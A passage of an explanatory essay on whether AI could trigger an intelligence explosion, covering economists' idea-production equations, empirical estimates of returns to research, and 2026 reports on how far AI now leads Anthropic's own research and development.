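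Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, asked whether designing machines might be like chess, where ratings had risen only steadily while inputs grew exponentially. The speed of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence would grow roughly as *T* log *T* over a time *T*. As *T* goes from 10 to 10,000, a straight line rises 1,000-fold and *T* log *T* rises 4,000-fold. Growth as *T* log *T* is slightly faster than growth under a square cost when work accumulates. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible but said that nobody could know, and he thought believers in an intelligence explosion should explain why machine design would be different.

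### More hardware

These models hold hardware fixed, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that a capable AI could acquire more. The essay quotes a follow-up post in which Naam says that the growth curves leave out hardware added over time. Suppose hardware grows fourfold a year. If the work required grows as the square of intelligence, intelligence also grows about fourfold a year. If the work required grows exponentially with intelligence, intelligence rises by about two levels a year, so progress is steady instead of logarithmic. Spending can't quadruple every year for long, though, so the AI's growth would eventually slow unless it made computation much cheaper.

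The essay also argues that an explosion can matter without continuing forever. Even the ceiling in the first column is an AI four times as intelligent as the entire team that built the first AI.

Naam's example was Intel, where tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores designed better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Each doubling took roughly the same time. This exponential growth is much faster than a square cost would allow with fixed resources, but the resources weren't fixed. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the Intel example can't show how much the feedback contributed.

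### The economists' equation

Economists separate the two effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>−β</sup>*R*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is the efficiency of a technology, *R* is the research effort and *θ* is a constant. The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency.

The exponent λ describes how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research effort produces 29% slower growth each time efficiency doubles.

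Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>. The growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, which means exponential growth, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists often use the ratio *r* = λ/β, so the threshold is *r* = 1. In the case of square cost with accumulating work, λ is 1 and β is 2, so *r* is one half.

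If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings take just under six years, and the eleventh takes three months. If instead λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so the first ten take 20 years and the eleventh takes four.

In the accelerating case, the software's efficiency would double infinitely many times within 7.7 years. Efficiency can't become infinite, so some limit missing from the equation must end the acceleration before then. In the slowing case, the software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in 20 years.

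### Estimates of the threshold

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates *r* for several fields. The ranges for the last four fields in the table are 90% intervals.

| Field | Estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| The chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
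| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Sample efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only SAT solvers have an interval entirely above the threshold. Each estimate for the last four fields uses a single average rate of progress and measures research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

The low figure for the US economy isn't reliable either. Research effort and productivity rose almost in step from 1948 to 2014, so the 66 yearly changes are only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent ones would be. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

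Stockfish has the best data. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, and the analysis used the number of tests per day as the research input. It estimated λ at 0.39, so ten times as many tests would make progress about 2.5 times as fast. But even with this data, the estimate of *r* depends on the method. The simplest method divides the growth in efficiency, 55% a year, by the growth in testing, 23% a year, which gives an *r* of 2.4, on the other side of the threshold.

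These fields do not include language model training. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that *r* for AI software was probably above 1, though the data left considerable doubt. Erdil and colleagues also mention that software may have improved partly because researchers had more computing power for experiments. If so, a company that copies its AI researchers without buying more chips would gain less than expected from *r*.

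How much AI researchers could speed up AI progress depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from leading AI companies. In one version of their model, thinking and experiments were good substitutes, but in another, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models, they were hardly substitutes at all. If the second version is right, a fixed supply of chips would hold back even an enormous number of AI researchers.

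### When discoveries get rarer

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models AI research as a system that generates candidate discoveries, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on them. In this model, each further discovery takes more candidates to find. Suppose the *k*th easiest discovery turns up with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*<sup>α</sup>, where α is greater than 1. Finding *D* different discoveries then takes a number of candidates proportional to *D*<sup>α</sup>. If α is 2, ten times as many discoveries take 100 times as many candidates. The number of candidates therefore grows as a power law, as in scaling laws for loss, not exponentially.

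Whether the feedback can keep up depends on whether the efficiency gains from discoveries add or compound. If each discovery adds 1% of the system's original efficiency, 100 discoveries double its efficiency. Making 1,000 takes 100 times the resources but raises efficiency only 11-fold, so the system doesn't speed up enough to keep pace. If each discovery instead adds 1% to the current efficiency, 1,000 discoveries raise it about 21,000-fold for the same resources, and progress accelerates. The theorem doesn't establish which case is closer to the truth.

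As discoveries become rarer, false results also make up a larger share of those that pass a check. Suppose a checker passes every genuine discovery and 1% of the wrong candidates. If one candidate in ten is a genuine discovery, the genuine results that pass outnumber the false ones by about 11 to 1. If only one in a thousand is, the false results outnumber the genuine ones by about 10 to 1. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. A system that proves theorems can avoid it by using a proof checker, but experiments on language models give noisy results, and retraining on false ones could make the next model worse.

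### The parts of research that have to wait

AI research involves long chains of dependent steps, because the result of one experiment often determines which one is worth running next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

A team that spends a month preparing a training run and two months running it can complete four rounds a year. If AI cuts the preparation to a day, the team can complete about six. With ten times the chips, it could try ten ideas in each round, but an idea that depends on their results would still have to wait two months.

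Researchers shorten the wait by testing ideas on small models. In one project that Anthropic describes, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and when a method doesn't transfer, researchers still have to run the slower experiments on large models.

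Companies can also overlap large training runs. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A run that starts before the previous one ends can't use everything learned from it, but the company doesn't have to wait for it to finish.

Better judgement would reduce the number of experiments that have to be run one after another. A researcher who needs 20 experiments finishes in half the time of one who needs 40, even if no experiment runs faster. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Mythos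 Preview's suggestion was judged better in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for a model released five months earlier. The test favoured the models because it used moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

### AI-led research in 2026

In 2016, Walsh pointed out that deep learning had not improved itself and that people had worked hard for every advance. By 2026, that was no longer true. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out to track the share of the company's AI research and development that is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale developed by Epoch AI, meaning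 that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

These percentages measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks while the slowest ones still wait for people or for training runs. The number of agents doesn't measure speed either. About 30,000 were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, but how much they speed up research depends on λ.

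Code output has grown even more. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software as in 2024, and by May Claude had written over 80% of the new code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality. Some of the code also does things nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. People now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it, and the company compares this to Amdahl's law.

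Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup was much lower. It said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October and put more weight on results than on output. Its main evidence was the 1.9-fold acceleration in the company's capability index since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

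Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already warned that such answers are hard to calibrate. Still, a large personal gain is compatible with a modest overall one. If a little under half of the original research time went on steps that AI doesn't speed up, making the rest 12 times faster would make the whole process 1.9 times faster, and making the rest instantaneous would raise that only to 2.1.

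The estimate of 1.9 also has weaknesses. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and said it wasn't confident.

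Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

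One year of faster progress also can't show whether *r* is above 1. Handing work from people to thousands of AI agents would give research a one-time speedup even if ideas were quickly getting much harder to find, and progress could slow again afterward. To estimate *r*, researchers would need to track several doublings of software efficiency after AI had taken over most of the work, and record how much computing power the agents and their experiments used. If each doubling took less time than the last on the same amount of hardware, the feedback would be outpacing the increase in research needed for each doubling.
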